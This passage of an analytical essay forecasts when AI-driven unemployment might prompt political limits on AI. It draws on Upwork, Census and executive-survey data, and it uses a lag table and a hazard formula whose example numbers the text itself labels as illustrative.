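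Freelancers on Upwork have lost a modest amount of work so far. Siddiq and Zhang, of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 of them from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand in the categories most exposed to AI fell by about 7%, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). Clients also paid less attention to education, experience and ratings, and more to price. Freelancers can therefore lose income without appearing in job-loss statistics.

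The study ended before the index's largest gains, so demand may have fallen further since then. But some clients are buying new kinds of work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours.

### How fast firms are adopting AI

The share of American businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Census Bureau survey data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates from the same survey that the share among firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30% in February to 40.7% in October. Large firms use AI more, so the 18% of firms using it last winter accounted for 32% of employment, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026).

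Other sources give much higher figures. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) puts the share of businesses that paid for AI in September at more than half. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, explains that one such figure, 55.9%, covers only businesses in the payment data of the company Ramp. The Census survey is meant to represent all employers, so it is the better guide to the whole economy. However, the Census Bureau broadened the survey's questions in November 2025, and since October 2026 an executive order has required it to ask about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI.

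Firms seem to predict their own AI use fairly well. In early 2025, about 9% expected to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that adoption by the end of June matched this. More than 20% expected to use it in the first half of 2026. Actual use through early May was between 17% and 20%, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), so adoption was slightly slower than planned.

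AI adoption has barely changed the number of people firms employ. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that last winter 2.0% of businesses told the Census Bureau that AI had reduced their workforce in the previous six months, while 2.3% said AI had increased it. Two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI, 2.6% had reported a reduction.

Executives expect somewhat more displacement in future. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. On average, they expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years. A cut of that size to the roughly 160 million American payroll jobs would eliminate 1.1 million jobs, or 31,000 a month. If each loss left someone unemployed for a year, the national unemployment rate would rise by about 0.2 percentage points, a tenth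 of Hall's two-point threshold. The executives answered in early 2026 or before, when the best agent completed less than 5% of the index's projects, and they may have changed their plans since.

### Adding up the political lags

A forecaster can estimate when a limit would arrive by adding the time each step takes. The table below starts from the point when AI can do enough of a job for employers to consider replacing people. Every value is illustrative, and while some come from a precedent, others are guesses.

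| Step | Fast case | Basis | Slow case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms adopt AI | 8 months | Rise in large firms' use from about 30% to 41% in 2026 | 36 months | Time for use among all firms to go from about 4% to 25%, under changing questions |
| Unemployment builds up | 12 months | Rise of more than two points during 2008 | 48 months | Weak hiring of young people since late 2022, with no rise in the national rate |
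| Voters blame AI | 2 months | Guess; some employers already name AI | 24 months | Guess; one congressional election cycle |
| Legislators pass a law | 4 months | California's SB 947, from its first Senate vote to signature | 24 months | Roughly the wait from early 2027 for a new president |
| The law takes effect | 4 months | Connecticut's disclosure law | 9 months | SB 947 |
| **Total** | **30 months** | | **141 months** | |

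If we count from November 2026, a law would take effect in May 2029 in the fast case and in August 2038 in the slow case. In the fast case, Congress would pass the bill in January 2029, just as a new president takes office. If Congress passed it a few weeks earlier, President Trump could still veto it, and Congress would have to start again.

The fast case requires a recession, quick agreement about its cause and a willing Congress, in immediate succession. Its legislative speed is also based on a state where one party held both the governorship and the legislature. Two and a half years is therefore closer to a lower bound than a best guess for a national limit adopted only after unemployment rises.

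But the steps can overlap. Legislators could draft a bill while unemployment was still rising, and voters could blame AI from the first large layoff. If voters came to blame AI and legislators passed the bill within the 12 months in which unemployment builds up, the fast case would take 24 months.

Whether a law in May 2029 would come in time depends on its purpose. The best agent gained 39 percentage points on the index in just over a year. At half that pace, it would complete between 85% and 90% of the projects by then, though the remaining ones may be harder. Most employers might still not have replaced the staff whose work AI could do, so a limit on deployment could save many jobs. But a limit meant to stop companies from building very capable AI would come after two and a half years of further progress.

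Slow adoption makes this worse because it delays job losses, and so the political reaction, while laboratories keep improving their models. The longer firms take to use what AI can already do, the more capable AI will be when voters start to object.

### A chance of limits that rises with unemployment

The forecaster who allowed for a war over Taiwan could use the same chance of interruption every year. For limits caused by job losses, the chance should depend on unemployment:

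h = a + b × max(0, U − U*)

Here h is the chance that a national limit strong enough to slow AI arrives in a given year, if none has arrived before. The baseline a covers limits that pass for other reasons, such as safety. U is the unemployment rate that politicians are reacting to, U* is the threshold, and b is how much each percentage point of unemployment above the threshold adds to h.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a is 3%, b is 10 percentage points, and U* is 6%, two points above the unemployment rate in November 2026. Suppose also that unemployment rises as in the second column below. If politicians react at once, the chance of a limit in 2029 is 3 + 10 × (7 − 6) = 13%, and the chance of one by the end of that year is 1 − 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.87, or 18%. In the columns with a lag, politicians respond to the unemployment rate of one or two years earlier.

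| Year | Unemployment rate | Limit by year's end, no lag | One-year lag | Two-year lag | Fixed 15% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4.5% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 15% |
| 2028 | 5.5% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 28% |
| 2029 | 7.0% | 18% | 9% | 9% | 39% |
| 2030 | 8.0% | 37% | 21% | 11% | 48% |
| 2031 | 9.0% | 58% | 39% | 23% | 56% |

With no lag, the total chance of a limit over five years is almost the same as with a fixed 15% a year, but the risk comes much later. If AI is expected to reach a dangerous level at the end of 2029, the chance of a limit before then is 39% with the fixed rate and 9% with a one-year lag. A fixed rate can therefore badly overstate how much protection job losses provide against fast AI progress.

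The formula also assumes that voters blame AI for all the unemployment above the threshold. A simple correction is to multiply b by the share of voters who do. If that share is a quarter, the five-year chance with no lag falls from 58% to 27%.

Unemployment may also never reach the threshold. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three paths to 2030, in which workers who lose their jobs to AI must look for work in other occupations. In the most modest path, AI raises unemployment by only about 0.1 percentage points. If nothing else raised unemployment, the chance of a limit would stay at 3% a year, or 14% over five years. A forecaster should therefore run the formula separately for each path and weight the results by how likely each path is, because using one average unemployment rate would hide the cases in which a limit is most likely.

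### What could shorten or lengthen the lag

Fear can replace the first two steps, as it did for screenwriters and taxi drivers. Fear may be weaker in ordinary workplaces. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5% over three years, while executives expected AI to reduce it. If the executives are right, many workers will be surprised, and their reaction will start later but may be angrier.

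Congress could also write a trigger in advance, so that a limit starts when unemployment rises above a set level. A trigger that waits for two quarters of high unemployment, like the one in Senator Schatz's draft, would replace the last three steps in the lag table with a wait of about six months. That would shorten the fast case from 30 months to 26 and the slow case from 141 months to 90. But a slow legislature, which would save the most time with a trigger, is also less likely to pass one.

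A recession would speed up the second step but could slow the third, because voters might blame the recession instead of AI. An election can speed up the reaction if it comes soon after unemployment rises. If unemployment rises just after an election, angry voters may have to wait two years to elect a new Congress and up to four to elect a new president.

Reduced hiring probably delays a political reaction the most, because it can go on for years without moving the national unemployment rate. If people blame the job losses on something other than AI, the reaction may never come, as may have happened with robots.

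Companies could also challenge a limit in court. If a judge suspended the law for a year, the fast case would take three and a half years, and AI would keep improving in the meantime. Rules that extend an existing licence or safety requirement may be easier to defend than a new ban, which is another reason to expect the first limits in licensed professions such as teaching and medicine.

### How limits can weaken the demand for more limits

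Era Dabla-Norris and Anton Korinek contrast two futures in a 2026 analysis for the Peterson Institute for International Economics. In their "runaway scenario", AI displaces workers on a large scale. In the other, Cameron reports, regulation and public scepticism keep AI from spreading everywhere, and the effect on jobs stays "manageable".

Large job losses would create political pressure for limits on AI, which would slow adoption and reduce the losses. That pressure would ease as the losses shrank.

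Suppose AI displaces 300,000 people a month, and voters press for new limits whenever monthly losses exceed 200,000. A law that prevents a third of the losses brings them down to 200,000, and the pressure stops. If better models then raise displacement by 10% a year, losses pass 200,000 again and voters demand another law. This process could continue for many years, keeping job losses near a level voters tolerate without stopping AI, because the people affected by job losses don't need AI to stop.

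Early success could also make a limit look unnecessary. If sceptical voters keep AI out of many workplaces and few people lose their jobs, employers can say the fears were exaggerated and ask for the rules to be lifted. By then, models would be much more capable than when the rules began. If the rules were lifted, firms might replace in one year the workers they would otherwise have replaced over five, and the job losses would be harder to absorb.

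Limits can outlast the pressure that produced them, as the tariffs on China and the dockworkers' ban on full automation have. A limit backed by an organised group is therefore less likely to fade than one that depends on general anger about unemployment.

### From a deployment limit to slower development

A ban on replacing workers with AI could slow the building of new models by reducing their funding. Suppose an AI company gets half its development budget from customers and half from investors. If a broad ban cuts its revenue by 20% and investors reduce their contribution in proportion, the company has 20% less to spend on development.

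The faster AI spending was growing, the shorter the delay a cut would cause. If a budget would otherwise have doubled every year, a single cut of 20% postpones any given level of spending by log(1 ÷ 0.8) ÷ log 2 = 0.32 years, or about four months. Better research methods could make up for some of that delay.

A lasting fall in growth matters far more. If the ban convinced investors that the market for AI would stay smaller, and spending grew by 50% a year instead of doubling, the company would need 5.1 years instead of three to increase its budget eightfold. For that to happen, investors would have to expect limits to spread to more occupations and survive the next election, and a rule that protects teachers in one state gives them little reason to expect that.

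If governments limited the deployment of AI, AI companies could recover some of the lost revenue. A hospital that must keep its nurses could still buy software that helps them, and a company that can't sell a replacement for accountants in the United States could sell one abroad. Workplace rules would do little to stop laboratories from using AI in their own research. A deployment limit would have to cover a large part of the economy, in several countries, to slow development by years instead of months.
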